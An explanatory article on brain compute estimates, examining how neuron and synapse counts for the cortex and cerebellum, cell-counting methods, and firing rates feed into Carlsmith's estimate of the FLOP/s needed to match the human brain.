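# Neuron counts and brain circuits in estimates of the computing power needed to match the human brain

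## What a brain compute estimate measures

A brain compute estimate gives the amount of computer arithmetic that would be enough to do what a human brain does. It is based on counts from neuroscience, mostly of brain cells and the connections between them, and is expressed in a unit from computing. Carlsmith (2020), in *How Much Computational Power Does It Take to Match the Human Brain?*, lists attempts going back to the mathematician John von Neumann in 1958. Carlsmith consulted more than 30 experts for the survey, which he wrote for the grant-maker Open Philanthropy. He found that people quite often describe the brain in units of computer arithmetic but much less often say what they mean by it.

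### Neurons, spikes and synapses

A neuron is a cell specialised for sending and receiving signals. Branching extensions called dendrites collect signals from other neurons, and a long fibre, the axon, carries the neuron's own signal away. Pumps in the cell's membrane keep the concentrations of sodium, potassium and other ions different on its two sides, which creates a small voltage across the membrane. Incoming signals raise or lower this voltage. If the voltage reaches a threshold, channels in the membrane open, ions flow in, and the voltage jumps briefly. This jump, called a spike, travels down the axon to the tips of its branches.

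Synapses, the junctions through which one neuron affects another, are at the tips of the axon. At a typical synapse, an arriving spike lets calcium into the end of the axon, which can trigger the release of a chemical called a neurotransmitter. The neurotransmitter crosses a very narrow gap and opens channels in the receiving neuron, shifting its voltage. Synapses differ in the size and direction of the shift they cause, and modellers often represent this strength as a single number, the synaptic weight. Weights change with the past activity of the two neurons, which is one of the main ways a brain learns. Many estimates count each arrival of one spike at one synapse, called a "spike through a synapse" for short.

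Besides sending spikes, neurons release some chemicals that drift to whole groups of cells, and glia, the brain's non-neuronal cells, appear to process some information too. Carlsmith's best guess is that these processes matter to what the brain does but add little to the computing power needed to match it, since most are slower, rarer or less precisely targeted than ordinary spikes.

The cerebral cortex and the cerebellum hold nearly all of the brain's neurons. The cerebral cortex, the brain's folded outer sheet, has about 16 billion. The cerebellum, a smaller structure at the back of the brain that is best known for coordinating movement, has about 69 billion. Almost all of the cerebellum's neurons are granule cells, which are tiny and have only a few inputs each. Very many granule cells send signals to each Purkinje cell, a large neuron. Purkinje cells provide the only output from the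 cerebellum's outer layer.

### FLOP, running and training

A floating-point operation, or FLOP, is one addition, subtraction, multiplication or division of two numbers stored in a form like scientific notation. FLOP/s is the number of these operations per second. When Carlsmith wrote, a V100, a processor widely used for AI, cost roughly $10,000 and performed up to about 10¹⁴ FLOP/s. The Fugaku supercomputer cost about $1 billion and performed about 4 × 10¹⁷ FLOP/s. An order of magnitude is a factor of ten, so Fugaku was between three and four orders of magnitude faster.

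Brains do not do arithmetic on floating-point numbers, as *Estimating the Scale of Digital Minds* (2026) points out, so every estimate has to convert brain activity into computer operations. The simplest conversion counts a spike through a synapse as a single addition, in which the computer adds the synapse's weight to the receiving neuron's voltage. It is debatable whether one addition is the right count. The approach assumes only that a computer with enough operations could do the same tasks as the brain, not that the brain is a computer of the familiar kind.

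Running compute is the FLOP/s needed to operate a finished system in real time. Training compute is the total number of FLOP, rather than a rate, used to produce the system by learning. ResNet-152, a network that classifies images, uses about 10¹⁰ FLOP on one image, while its training took about 10¹⁹, a billion times as much. Training takes so much compute because it involves running the system over and over. DeepMind's Go-playing program AlphaGo Zero, for example, trained on about 5 million games. A brain compute estimate measures running compute. It includes the compute an adult brain uses for day-to-day learning, but not the compute it took to produce an adult brain.

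AI forecasters want the figure because the human brain is their only example of a system with human abilities. Early forecasters, including Hans Moravec and Ray Kurzweil, asked when computers would match the brain. More recent forecasters also use the figure to guess how large a system someone would have to train, and from that how much the training would cost.

### Enough bricks for a bridge

Carlsmith tries to estimate a number F such that, for any cognitive task the human brain can do, F FLOP/s would be enough to do it, given the right software. He defines a task as a specified relation between inputs and outputs. His examples include reading a description of a complex software problem and producing code that solves it within an hour, and reviewing a paper submitted to the journal *Nature* within a week. The deadlines matter because a rate of computation means little for a task with no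 time limit. The estimate does not address consciousness or personal identity. If a task also needs a body, F covers only the brain's part.

The proviso about software is important because the hardware can exist long before anybody knows how to write or train the program. Carlsmith says more than once that his figures do not imply that human-level AI is near.

He explains the logic of the estimate with an analogy. Somebody wants to build a brick bridge over a river and wonders whether they have enough bricks. The only bridge they know of is made of steel. They can still study it, work out how many bricks would do the job of a given amount of steel, and end up confident that, say, 100,000 bricks are enough. But they won't know the minimum, because a better design might need far fewer bricks, and they can't learn how efficient a bridge can be by studying only one.

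The computing power sufficient to match the brain on a task is sometimes far greater than the minimum the task requires. A person who multiplies two 32-bit numbers in their head uses a great many spikes to do what a computer does in one FLOP. Carlsmith grants that this example is a little unfair, since evolution did not shape the brain for long multiplication, and recognising predators or food would be a better test of what its tissue can do. Paul Christiano, a technical adviser to Open Philanthropy, expected that the brain performs at least some tasks using most of its resources and in close to the most efficient way possible. If he is right, the sufficient figure and the minimum are closer than the multiplication example suggests. Carlsmith did not investigate the claim.

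Without it, a brain-based figure is an upper bound on the minimum computation needed. *Thoughts on hardware / compute requirements for AGI* treats the brain's computation this way, as an upper bound on what artificial general intelligence, a machine with broadly human abilities, would need. Anyone arguing that such a machine must wait for better hardware needs a lower bound, which the brain does not provide. Counting all 69 billion neurons in the cerebellum is therefore cautious when estimating an upper bound, but could greatly overstate the minimum.

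How many FLOP/s are "equivalent" to a brain is a different question. Like asking how many bricks are equivalent to a steel bridge, it has no answer until the person asking says what they want to know. The word "equivalent" can be harmless if the writer admits that it is a convention. *The Cognitive Kardashev Scale* (2026), which measures the computing capacity of civilisations in "brain-equivalents" of 10¹⁶ FLOP/s, states that the unit is for reference and that this much hardware would not necessarily reproduce a mind.

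Carlsmith considered several candidate definitions and found none very satisfying. At Christiano's suggestion, he tested whether a definition of the brain's FLOP/s would also give the right answer for an ordinary chip. One definition is the computing power needed to simulate the system's lowest-level working parts. In a V100 chip, these might be the transistors, and simulating them all would take far more than the 10¹⁴ FLOP/s the chip performs. Another definition is the computing power needed to carry out the brain's algorithm. This requires choosing a level at which to describe the algorithm, and the right level is unclear even for a machine that engineers understand completely. When the MOS 6502, a 1970s microprocessor, runs the video game *Donkey Kong*, copying how it does so could mean copying each transistor, each logic gate, or only the overall architecture.

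He had more hope for defining a system's compute by its usefulness, as the fewest FLOP/s that would be enough for any useful task a perfectly skilled programmer could get the system to do. This definition gives the correct figure for the V100, 10¹⁴ FLOP/s. It is harder to apply to a brain, because it requires a line between programming the brain and rebuilding it.

Copying a particular brain is more demanding than any of these. *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* (Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues, 2025) follows Anders Sandberg and Nick Bostrom's 2008 framework and calls a model an emulation only if it produces the brain's outputs through the same internal causes, at a chosen level of detail. The report gives the example of a language model trained on someone's diary. The model might imitate the writer's style well, but it would most likely make something up if a user asked about a childhood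 memory that the diary never mentions. An emulation would find the memory or report that it was missing.

The computing power needed for emulation depends heavily on the level of detail. Sandberg and Bostrom's rough figures run from 10¹⁵ FLOP/s, for a model of populations of neurons, to 10⁴³ FLOP/s, for one that follows the random behaviour of single molecules. The definition of emulation also determines which cells to include. Zanichelli and colleagues reserve the words "whole brain" for models with at least 90% of the neurons, and a model of everything except the cerebellum would have only about a fifth of them. An estimate of the computing power needed to do the brain's tasks has no such rule, so it can leave out the cerebellum's granule cells if a machine can do those tasks with nothing resembling them.

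### Memory and the movement of data

Besides doing arithmetic, a computer must store the numbers and move them to its arithmetic units in time, or those units sit idle. Carlsmith deliberately assumes that memory and bandwidth, the speed at which data can move, are adequate, so that he can isolate the operations that a task with a time limit would still require. He also focused on operations because his colleague Ajeya Cotra needed figures in FLOP/s for her work on training costs. We therefore can't tell from his numbers which actual machines could match a brain.

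The resources that a compute estimate leaves out, such as memory, are often the ones that run short in brain modelling. Eugene Izhikevich ran a large brain simulation in the 2000s whose synaptic weights would have filled 10,000 terabytes of memory. He did not have that much, so he had to regenerate the simulated anatomy at every time-step. Zanichelli and colleagues estimate that simulating a mouse brain takes around 10¹⁴ FLOP/s, which a single modern GPU (the kind of chip on which most AI runs) can manage. But the same model needs 1 to 2 terabytes of memory, and the GPU they use for comparison holds 288 gigabytes, so storage alone would take four to seven GPUs.

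The mismatch is larger for a human brain. A single V100 can perform 10¹⁴ FLOP/s, which is within the range of 10¹³ to 10¹⁷ that Carlsmith thinks plausible for the whole brain. But he calculates that if each synaptic weight takes one byte, the brain's 10¹⁴ to 10¹⁵ synapses would fill the memory of about 3,000 to 30,000 V100s.

Brains and computers are hard to compare partly because they are laid out differently. In Open Philanthropy's *Discussions with Dr. Adam Marblestone*, notes of exchanges from 2019 and 2020, Marblestone, then a research scientist at Google DeepMind, observes that the brain keeps long-term memory and computing in the same place. A conventional computer separates them and may need many extra operations to find and update stored data. He also thinks much of the brain's hardware may serve to store and look up memories. If so, a synapse count would be better evidence about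 memory than about arithmetic, and converting it into FLOP/s would hide that difference.

### The cerebellum's share of the budget

A numerical estimate still requires counting something, but as Carlsmith puts it, "You can't just pick a thing to count, and count it." The brain opens and closes ion channels many more times per second than it passes spikes through synapses, and either event could be counted as an "operation".

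Joseph Carlsmith thinks 10¹⁵ FLOP/s is more likely than not enough to match the human brain. Dividing this evenly among the brain's neurons gives the cerebellum 8 × 10¹⁴ FLOP/s, because it has 69 billion of the roughly 86 billion neurons, or 80%. The cortex and everything else share the remaining 2 × 10¹⁴. Dividing it by mass instead gives the cerebellum, which is about a tenth of the brain's mass, 10¹⁴ FLOP/s and the rest of the brain 9 × 10¹⁴.

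The total is unchanged, but the cerebellum's share of it has changed by a factor of eight. Carlsmith has the same problem when he estimates the visual cortex's share of the brain. He uses its share of neurons, but notes that its share of mass, energy use or synapses might be larger, because the cortex as a whole has a larger share of these than of neurons.

The two divisions assign different amounts of computing power to the average cerebellar neuron, which is almost always a granule cell. On the figures above, a gram of cerebellum holds about 36 times as many neurons as an average gram of the rest of the brain. If every neuron is assigned the same computing power, that gram needs about 36 times as much as a gram elsewhere. If every gram is assigned the same computing power, the average cerebellar neuron gets about one thirty-sixth as much as a neuron elsewhere. Both assignments are conventions,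 and neither is based on measurements of what a granule cell computes.

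## How many neurons and synapses each part has

Nobody had directly counted the neurons in a whole human brain until 2009. Textbooks put the number at 100 billion, usually without a reference. In 2007, Herculano-Houzel and Roberto Lent informally surveyed senior neuroscientists. Most believed the figure was already known, but none could name an original source for it (Herculano-Houzel, 2009, *The Human Brain in Numbers*). Other published figures ranged from 3 billion in 1895 to 1 trillion in 1981 (Goriely, 2024, *Eighty-six billion and counting*).

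The closest thing to a sourced total for the brain's neurons came from adding counts of separate parts. In 1988 Williams and Herrup added 12 to 15 billion neurons for the cerebral hemispheres, 70 billion for the cerebellum and fewer than 1 billion for the brainstem, and got about 85 billion. Herculano-Houzel points out that with newer counts for the cerebral cortex (21 to 26 billion) and the cerebellum (101 billion), the same sum is over 120 billion. Most of the increase comes from the cerebellum.

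### Counting cells in slices

To get these partial counts, anatomists cut a structure into slices, counted the cells in a small sample of them under a microscope, and scaled up. A large cell extends through more slices than a small one, so counting everything visible in thin slices counts large cells too often. Older methods corrected for this by assuming a size and shape for the cells. Walløe, Pakkenberg and Fabricius (2014), in *Stereological estimation of total cell numbers*, warn that such assumptions seldom hold and that the resulting error can't be detected from the data.

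Stereology, the modern version of slice counting, gives every cell the same chance of being counted, whatever its size. The observer focuses a microscope down through each thick slice and counts a cell only at the depth where it first comes into focus. The observer can then estimate the total by multiplying the density of cells by the volume of the structure, or by counting the cells in a known fraction of the tissue and dividing by that fraction.

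Walløe and colleagues sampled known fractions of the cerebral hemispheres of four Danes aged 62 to 71. In one of the brains, they took one slice in 200, examined one fifty-thousandth of the area and 38% of the thickness of those slices, and counted 325 neurons. Multiplying the three fractions gives 3.8 × 10⁻⁸, so each neuron counted represents about 26 million. That gives roughly 8.6 billion neurons in one hemisphere and 17 billion in both.

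Slices preserve the anatomy, so researchers can see where the cells are and reuse the same brain in later studies. But when they sample the slices, they have to account for cell density that changes sharply from place to place, and sampling an entire human brain this way is slow.

### Dissolving the tissue

The isotropic fractionator, a cell-counting method that Herculano-Houzel and Lent published in 2005, deals with uneven tissue by turning it into a uniform liquid. Azevedo, Carvalho and colleagues used it in *Equal numbers of neuronal and nonneuronal cells* (2009) to count the cells in the brains of four men aged 50, 51, 54 and 71. The men had died of non-neurological causes and had shown no cognitive impairment.

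The team preserved each brain in a fixative and divided it into three regions: the cerebellum, the cerebral cortex together with the white matter beneath it, and the rest. They left out the medulla, the lowest part of the brainstem, because the autopsies had cut through it at different levels. They then ground up each region, piece by piece, in a detergent solution that dissolves the outer membranes of cells but leaves their nuclei whole. This produced a suspension of loose nuclei. Each nucleus should correspond to one cell, although *Larger Fish Have Larger Brains With More Neurons* notes that this assumes no cells are lost during processing and no brain cell has two nuclei.

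A dye that binds to DNA makes all the nuclei glow under a fluorescence microscope. The researchers shake the suspension until the nuclei spread evenly, count those in a tiny measured volume, and scale the count up to the whole suspension. *Cellular Composition of the Brain of a Northern Minke Whale* reports counts from four samples of each suspension, each sample measuring 40 or 100 nanolitres and containing 60 to 300 nuclei.

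This gives the number of cells of all kinds. To find out how many are neurons, the researchers add an antibody that attaches to NeuN, a protein found in the nuclei of most neurons but not in glia. Azevedo and colleagues examined at least 500 nuclei at a time and recorded what fraction carried the label. They calculated that the cerebellum had 85 billion cells, of which about 81%, or 69 billion, were labelled neurons. The work took four to six weeks per brain.

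The antibody does not label Purkinje cells, neurons of the inferior olive (a brainstem structure that sends signals to the Purkinje cells), or neurons of the dentate nucleus, which relays much of the cerebellum's output. Azevedo and colleagues therefore counted all of these as non-neuronal. This hardly affects the total, since there are only about 30 million Purkinje cells. But the best-known count of the cerebellum's neurons leaves out Purkinje cells, which are the only cells that carry signals out of the cerebellar cortex.

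Azevedo and colleagues found an average of 86.1 billion neurons per brain, with a standard deviation of 8.1 billion. The table shows how the neurons were distributed across the parts of the brain. The densities are calculated from the masses and neuron counts.

| Region | Mass (g) | Share of mass | Neurons (billions) | Share of neurons | Other cells (billions) | Neurons per gram (millions) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
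| Cerebral cortex, with white matter | 1,233 | 82% | 16.3 | 19% | 60.8 | 13 |
| Cerebellum | 154 | 10% | 69.0 | 80% | 16.0 | 450 |
| Rest of the brain | 118 | 8% | 0.7 | under 1% | 7.7 | 6 |
| Whole brain | 1,509 | 100% | 86.1 | 100% | 84.6 | 57 |

About half of the mass listed as cortex in the table is white matter, the bundles of axons beneath the folded grey matter. The grey matter alone makes up 42% of the brain's mass, so it has about 26 million neurons per gram. Even with its white matter included, the cerebellum has about 17 times as many neurons per gram.

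The neuron count for the rest of the brain is too low, because some neurons there lack NeuN. But even if all 8.4 billion cells in that region were neurons, it would hold only about 9% of the brain's neurons.

The count also contradicted a common claim that glia outnumber neurons ten to one. Von Bartheld, Bahney and Herculano-Houzel (2016) reviewed 150 years of cell counting in *The search for true numbers of neurons and glial cells* and concluded that the evidence from tissue slices had always supported a ratio of about one to one. The usual figure of a trillion glial cells had persisted for half a century without support, while actual counts implied 40 to 130 billion.

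### How firm the 86 billion is

Goriely accepts the counting method for the sake of argument but objects to what people conclude from four brains. Azevedo and colleagues did not publish the four individual totals, but Goriely reconstructed them. Their paper gives the lowest and highest values, and he calculated the other two from the mean, which fixes their sum, and the standard deviation, which fixes how far apart they are. The totals are 78.82, 79.72, 90.30 and 95.40 billion neurons.

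The standard deviation of 8.1 billion measures how much these four men differed from one another. To estimate how well their average represents men in general, Goriely divides the standard deviation by the square root of the sample size, which gives 4.05 billion, and multiplies the result by 3.18, the factor for a 95% confidence interval with four observations. The margin is about 13 billion either way. On this evidence, the average man has between 73 and 99 billion neurons.

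In a second study, published in 2013, Lent's group used the same technique on the brains of five women aged 71 to 84 without cognitive impairment. The women had between 62.1 and 72.1 billion neurons, with an average of 67.3 billion and a confidence interval of 61 to 73 billion. Every woman had fewer neurons than every man in the earlier study. If both groups came from the same population, a separation this complete between groups of this size would occur by chance only about once in 63 tries.

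Goriely considers several explanations for the gap and finds none convincing. The women's brains were lighter, averaging 1,291 grams against 1,509 for the men's, and scaling their neuron count up in proportion would bring it to 78.6 billion. But among the five women, heavier brains did not have more neurons: the second-heaviest had the fewest and the second-lightest had the most. Neither sex nor normal ageing has a known effect large enough to account for the gap. Differences in how the tissue was dissected or handled might explain it, but nobody has measured how much these affect the results.

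Lent, who had jointly led the 2009 study, defends the figure in a reply in the same journal, *Yes, the human brain has around 86 billion neurons* (2025). He stresses how hard it is to do this work on human brains after death, though he too recommends caution in using neuron counts. Christopher von Bartheld also replied. According to *86 Billion Neurons in the Human Brain Explain Our Human Nature* (2026), a blog post about the exchange, he agreed that it would be absurd to say that all human brains have exactly 86 billion neurons, but argued that rough estimates and ranges are still worth having because people differ so much.

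Stereologists who examined 94 Danes found between 14.7 and 32.0 billion neurons in the neocortex, which makes up most of the cerebral cortex, with averages of about 23 billion for men and 19 billion for women. *The uniqueness of the human brain* compares three studies with average cortical counts of 16.5, 21 and 10.2 billion. Variation this large is a good reason not to expect a single number, but it does not explain why two small groups counted by the same technique failed to overlap at all. Goriely's suspicion of an unidentified error in the procedure therefore seems reasonable.

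The dispute over the neuron count matters less for estimates of computing power than for anatomy. The range from 61 to 99 billion neurons is a factor of about 1.6, while Carlsmith's plausible range for the brain's FLOP/s spans a factor of 10,000. The division of neurons between the cerebellum and the rest of the brain matters more for these estimates.

### Granule cells and Purkinje cells

Published counts of the granule cells differ by about a factor of two. Williams and Herrup's 70 billion came from a 1975 study by Lange. *A quantitative study of the human cerebellum with unbiased stereological techniques* (Andersen, Korbo and Pakkenberg, 1992) reports 101 billion for five elderly men, and a 2003 slice-based study of 19 men found 109 billion. A 2004 textbook chapter on the cerebellum by Rodolfo Llinás and his co-authors gives about 50 billion. The fractionator's 69 billion falls between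 these figures.

The fractionator, the slice-based method, or both probably have a systematic error. Faulty labelling cannot explain why the fractionator gives a much lower count. Azevedo and colleagues found only 85 billion cells in total in the cerebellum, which is below the 101 billion estimated from slices even if every cell was a granule cell. Chance differences between the men are also an unlikely explanation, because Goriely's calculation, applied to the cerebellum alone, gives intervals that do not overlap: 58 to 80 billion for the fractionator and 85 to 117 billion for Andersen and colleagues. Walløe and colleagues judge the fractionator reliable for total numbers, but their comparison with slice-based counts left out the cerebellum.

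The cerebellum has most of the brain's neurons on any of these counts. Its share is about 75% with 50 billion granule cells and Azevedo and colleagues' figures for the other regions, and about 83% with 109 billion granule cells and 21 billion neurons in the cortex. The cerebellum also has most of the neurons in other mammals' brains. In *The elephant brain in numbers*, Herculano-Houzel, Avelino-de-Souza and colleagues (2014) found that its share reaches 97.5% in the African elephant.

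Purkinje cells are far rarer than granule cells. Andersen and colleagues counted 30.5 million, and the 2003 study found 28 million. *On the number of Purkinje cells in the human cerebellum* (1989) reports an average of 14.8 million in four women aged 71 to 93. A study of infants who died in their first year supports the higher figures. It found 12 to 14 million in each half of the cerebellum, or 24 to 28 million in all. With 30.5 million Purkinje cells and 69 billion granule cells, there are about 2,300 granule cells for each Purkinje cell.

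### Synapses in the cortex and the whole brain

Researchers know the number of synapses much less precisely than the number of neurons. AI Impacts' *Scale of the Human Brain*, a reference page from a research group that studies AI forecasting, starts with the neocortex. Studies of tissue slices suggest it has about 20 billion neurons with an average of 7,000 synapses each, or 1.4 × 10¹⁴ synapses in total. Textbook figures for the cerebral cortex range from 0.6 × 10¹⁴ to 2.4 × 10¹⁴, partly because the lowest figure assumes 10 billion cortical neurons and the highest assumes 20 billion.

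AI Impacts knew of no convincing measurements of synapse density outside the cortex, so it scaled up its estimate for the neocortex to cover the whole brain. The neocortex takes up about 80% of the brain's volume, so if the number of synapses is proportional to volume, the whole brain has about 1.3 times as many as the neocortex. The neocortex uses about 44% of the brain's energy, so if the number is proportional to energy use, the whole brain has 2.3 times as many. These ratios give AI Impacts' range of 1.8 to 3.2 × 10¹⁴ synapses for the whole brain.

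Many sources give a wider range, from 10¹⁴ to 10¹⁵ synapses. AI Impacts found this range on a website without a citation or explanation. It also quotes an encyclopedia article that estimates a three-year-old child has 10¹⁵ synapses, declining to 1 to 5 × 10¹⁴ in adulthood. Some of the higher figures may therefore describe children.

### A synapse count for the cerebellum

The cerebellum's regular wiring allows a better estimate of its synapse count than scaling up from the cortex. Each granule cell sends its axon up towards the surface, where it splits in two and runs in opposite directions as a parallel fibre. The fibre passes through the flat, densely branched dendrites of many Purkinje cells and forms synapses with some of them. These synapses make up most of the cerebellum's total. One can estimate their number by multiplying the number of granule cells by the synapses each forms with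 Purkinje cells, or the number of Purkinje cells by the synapses each receives from parallel fibres.

From the granule cells' end, Llinás and his co-authors estimate that one parallel fibre makes 80 to 100 synapses with Purkinje cells. For 69 billion granule cells this gives

69 × 10⁹ × (80 to 100) = 5.5 to 6.9 × 10¹² synapses.

From the other end, AI Impacts cites a figure of up to 200,000 synapses on one Purkinje cell. With Andersen and colleagues' count of Purkinje cells this gives

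30.5 × 10⁶ × 200,000 = 6.1 × 10¹² synapses.

The two results agree well, but partly by luck, because the first uses a granule cell count from the fractionator and the second a Purkinje cell count from slices. If both counts come from Andersen and colleagues, who counted the two types of cell in the same five men, the estimate from granule cells is 8.1 to 10.1 × 10¹² synapses and the estimate from Purkinje cells is still 6.1 × 10¹². They differ by a factor of 1.3 to 1.7, and the gap could be larger because 200,000 synapses per Purkinje cell is a maximum and the average may be lower.

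Uncertainty about how many contacts each parallel fibre makes could explain a gap of this size. Llinás and colleagues describe a fibre about 6 millimetres long that contacts one in every three to five Purkinje cells it passes. At one in three, the fibre makes 1.7 times as many contacts as at one in five. Andersen and colleagues' 101 billion granule cells would each need to make about 60 contacts, instead of 80 to 100, to match the figure of 200,000 synapses per Purkinje cell.

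The low Purkinje cell count from 1989 makes the mismatch bigger. With 14.8 million Purkinje cells and 69 billion granule cells, 80 to 100 contacts per granule cell would give each Purkinje cell 370,000 to 470,000 synapses, about twice the maximum. This is another reason to prefer a count near 30 million, although the Purkinje cell count comes from elderly women and the granule cell count from men.

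By these figures, the cerebellum's other synapses add little. Each granule cell has only four or five dendrites, each taking input from one of the mossy fibres that bring signals into the cerebellum. These connections add about 3 × 10¹¹ synapses. Each Purkinje cell makes around 1,000 contacts with the cells it sends signals to, or 3 × 10¹⁰ in total. This calculation omits the synapses that parallel fibres form with several kinds of smaller cell that regulate the circuit. A round figure of 7 × 10¹² synapses is reasonable for the cerebellum, and 10¹³ would allow for the higher granule cell counts.

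This result also makes the upper part of AI Impacts' range doubtful. Suppose the whole brain has 3.2 × 10¹⁴ synapses, with 1.4 × 10¹⁴ in the neocortex and 0.07 × 10¹⁴ in the cerebellum. The remaining 1.7 × 10¹⁴ would have to be almost entirely in the rest of the brain, where Azevedo and colleagues found 0.7 billion neurons. Those neurons would need an average of about 250,000 synapses each, more than the most heavily connected Purkinje cell has. Unless the neocortex has many more synapses than 1.4 × 10¹⁴, the low end of the range looks more plausible, even if the antibody failed to label many neurons in the rest of the brain.

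### Why one average per neuron goes wrong

A common shortcut for estimating the number of synapses in the brain is to multiply its number of neurons by an average number of synapses per neuron. *On human nanoscale synaptome*, which estimates how much storage a description of all the brain's synapses would take, halves this product because each synapse joins two neurons and would otherwise be counted twice. The shortcut can give a correct total only if the average represents all types of neuron in their true proportions.

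Estimates often use an average number of synapses per neuron that comes from the cortex. AI Impacts traced one such error to the encyclopedia article, which multiplied 7,000 synapses per neuron by 100 billion neurons to get 7 × 10¹⁴ synapses, although its source gave 7,000 only for neurons in the neocortex. Applying this average to the cerebellum's 69 billion neurons gives 4.8 × 10¹⁴ synapses in the cerebellum alone, about 70 times the figure based on the cerebellum's own wiring.

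The cortex and cerebellum together have about 1.47 × 10¹⁴ synapses and 85 billion neurons, or roughly 1,700 synapses per neuron. Applying this average to both parts gives the correct total but the wrong number of synapses for each. The table compares these numbers with the separate counts, using the neocortex's synapse count for the whole cortex.

| Region | Neurons (billions) | Synapses, counted separately | Synapses per neuron | Synapses, at one average for both |
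|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cerebral cortex | 16.3 | 1.4 × 10¹⁴ | about 8,600 | 0.28 × 10¹⁴ |
| Cerebellum | 69.0 | 0.07 × 10¹⁴ | about 100 | 1.19 × 10¹⁴ |

Using a single average of about 1,700 synapses per neuron wrongly assigns 1.12 × 10¹⁴ of the cortex's synapses, about three-quarters of the brain's total, to the cerebellum. Hardly any neuron in either region has close to 1,700 synapses. A typical cerebellar granule cell has about 100, mostly outputs, and a typical cortical neuron has several thousand.

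The cerebellum has about 80% of the brain's neurons and 10% of its mass, but only about 4% of its synapses if the brain's total is at the low end of AI Impacts' range. If Carlsmith's 10¹⁵ FLOP/s were divided among the parts of the brain in proportion to their synapses, the cerebellum would get about 4 × 10¹³ FLOP/s, a twentieth of what it would get in proportion to its neurons.

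## Turning counts into operations per second

The usual way to convert counts of cells and synapses into FLOP/s is to estimate how many operations per second a computer would need to model them. Carlsmith calls this the mechanistic method. A process inside a neuron can affect what the brain does only by changing the signals that the neuron sends to other cells, so the model can leave out any internal detail it doesn't need to send the right signals in response to its inputs.

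Most estimates multiply the number of synapses by an average firing rate, and treat each spike through a synapse as one unit of computation. In 1989, Ralph Merkle used 10¹⁵ synapses and 10 spikes per second, and got 10¹⁶ operations per second. In 1996, Robert Freitas used 10¹⁰ neurons with 1,000 synapses each and the same firing rate, and got 10¹⁴ bits per second. In 1999, Kurzweil used 10¹⁴ connections and a rate of 200 per second, and got 2 × 10¹⁶ calculations per second. Carlsmith found results between 10¹² and 10¹⁷, in various units, and attributes most of the spread to different synapse counts and firing rates. These estimates all assume that a spike through a synapse is one unit of computation, so they would all be wrong if that assumption failed.

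### Carlsmith's formula

Carlsmith divides the cost into three parts:

Total FLOP/s = standard neuron signalling + learning + other signalling mechanisms

Standard neuron signalling has two parts. Synaptic transmission is the effect of an arriving spike on the receiving neuron. A firing decision is the process by which all of a neuron's inputs determine whether it spikes.

For synaptic transmission, he multiplies the number of synapses, the spikes that each receives per second, and the FLOP that each spike costs:

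(10¹⁴ to 10¹⁵) × (0.1 to 1) × (1 to 100) = 10¹³ to 10¹⁷ FLOP/s

The low figure of 1 FLOP is for adding the synapse's weight to the receiving neuron's voltage. The computer doesn't need to multiply, because a spike either arrives or doesn't, so it adds either the whole weight or nothing. The addition can also be less precise than a standard FLOP, which uses 32-bit numbers. Published estimates suggest that a neuron's voltage carries only 6 or 7 bits of usable precision, and Carlsmith guesses that 8-bit arithmetic would be adequate.

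The high figure of 100 FLOP allows for details that a single addition omits. After a spike arrives, the channels at a synapse open and close over milliseconds, and the engineer Rahul Sarpeshkar allots 40 FLOP to this. The remaining 60 would cover other complications, such as randomness in how synapses release neurotransmitter. Most neural network models omit this randomness.

For firing decisions, Carlsmith assumes that the computer recalculates the state of every neuron at every time-step, whether or not the neuron fires. He takes existing neuron models at three levels of detail and multiplies the operations per second that each model needs for one neuron by 10¹¹ neurons.

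| Level of detail | FLOP per time-step | Time-step | FLOP/s per neuron, rounded | FLOP/s for 10¹¹ neurons |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 1 | 10 ms | 100 | 10¹³ |
| Middle | 13 | 1 ms | 10,000 | 10¹⁵ |
| High | 120 | 0.1 ms | 1,000,000 | 10¹⁷ |

Neurons add about as many operations per second to the estimate as synapses do, even though the brain has thousands of times more synapses. This is because the formula counts operations for a synapse only when a spike arrives, which happens once a second or less, but counts them for a neuron at every time-step, typically a thousand times a second or more.

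Carlsmith estimates that learning takes from less than 1 to 100 FLOP per spike through a synapse. Simple rules that adjust a synapse based on the activity of the neurons on either side take perhaps 3 to 5 FLOP per update. Gradient descent, the standard way to train artificial networks, roughly doubles the computation needed to run a network without learning. Many of the brain's changes are slow. In adult mice, only 3% to 5% of dendritic spines, the tiny protrusions on which many synapses sit, appeared or disappeared over two weeks. Carlsmith counts learning among the largest uncertainties in the method because neuroscientists disagree about how the brain learns. Other kinds of signalling, such as signalling by glia and drifting chemicals, add nothing significant to his total.

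Three ranges of 10¹³ to 10¹⁷ strictly add up to 3 × 10¹³ to 3 × 10¹⁷, but Carlsmith leaves the total at 10¹³ to 10¹⁷ because he thinks the exact sum would be misleadingly precise. The close match between the ranges doesn't show that separate lines of evidence agree. He started from 1 FLOP per spike through a synapse, and noted that allowing 10 to 100 times more would cover the complications he had found.

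He concludes that 10¹⁵ FLOP/s is more likely than not enough to match the brain, and that there is less than a 10% chance that more than 10²¹ is needed. The gap is wide because the method could go wrong in several ways. If the computer had to update every synapse each millisecond instead of waiting for a spike, it would need at least 10¹⁷ to 10¹⁸ FLOP/s, even at 1 FLOP per update.

Carlsmith finds the reasons to expect a lower figure stronger. One is that the same method would greatly overestimate the computing power of a V100 chip. Counting one FLOP for each of its roughly 2 × 10¹⁰ transistors at each of its 10⁹ clock cycles per second gives 2 × 10¹⁹ FLOP/s, about 200,000 times what the chip performs. Recordings from living brains also suggest that many neurons do overlapping work. One study found that about ten variables could describe the activity of a local network of thousands of neurons.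 If a program can model such a group as a whole, it doesn't need to simulate each cell separately.

### How often neurons fire

Many older estimates assume that neurons fire 10 to 200 times a second, which would take more energy than the brain can supply. After each spike, pumps use energy to restore the cell's ions. In 2003, the neuroscientist Peter Lennie calculated that the energy supply of the human cortex could support an average of 0.16 spikes per second for each neuron. When he chose assumptions that all tended to underestimate the energy a spike uses, the average rose only to 0.94. By his calculation, 1.8 spikes per second would use more energy than the whole brain normally consumes, and 13 would use more than the whole body.

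Recordings from living animals give higher numbers for some cells, with typical rates from 0.01 to 10 spikes per second. But electrodes are more likely to pick up cells that fire often. By one estimate, more than 90% of the neurons in the cat's primary visual cortex fire so rarely that ordinary recordings miss them. Carlsmith therefore gives most weight to the energy calculation, which gives his range of 0.1 to 1 spikes per second.

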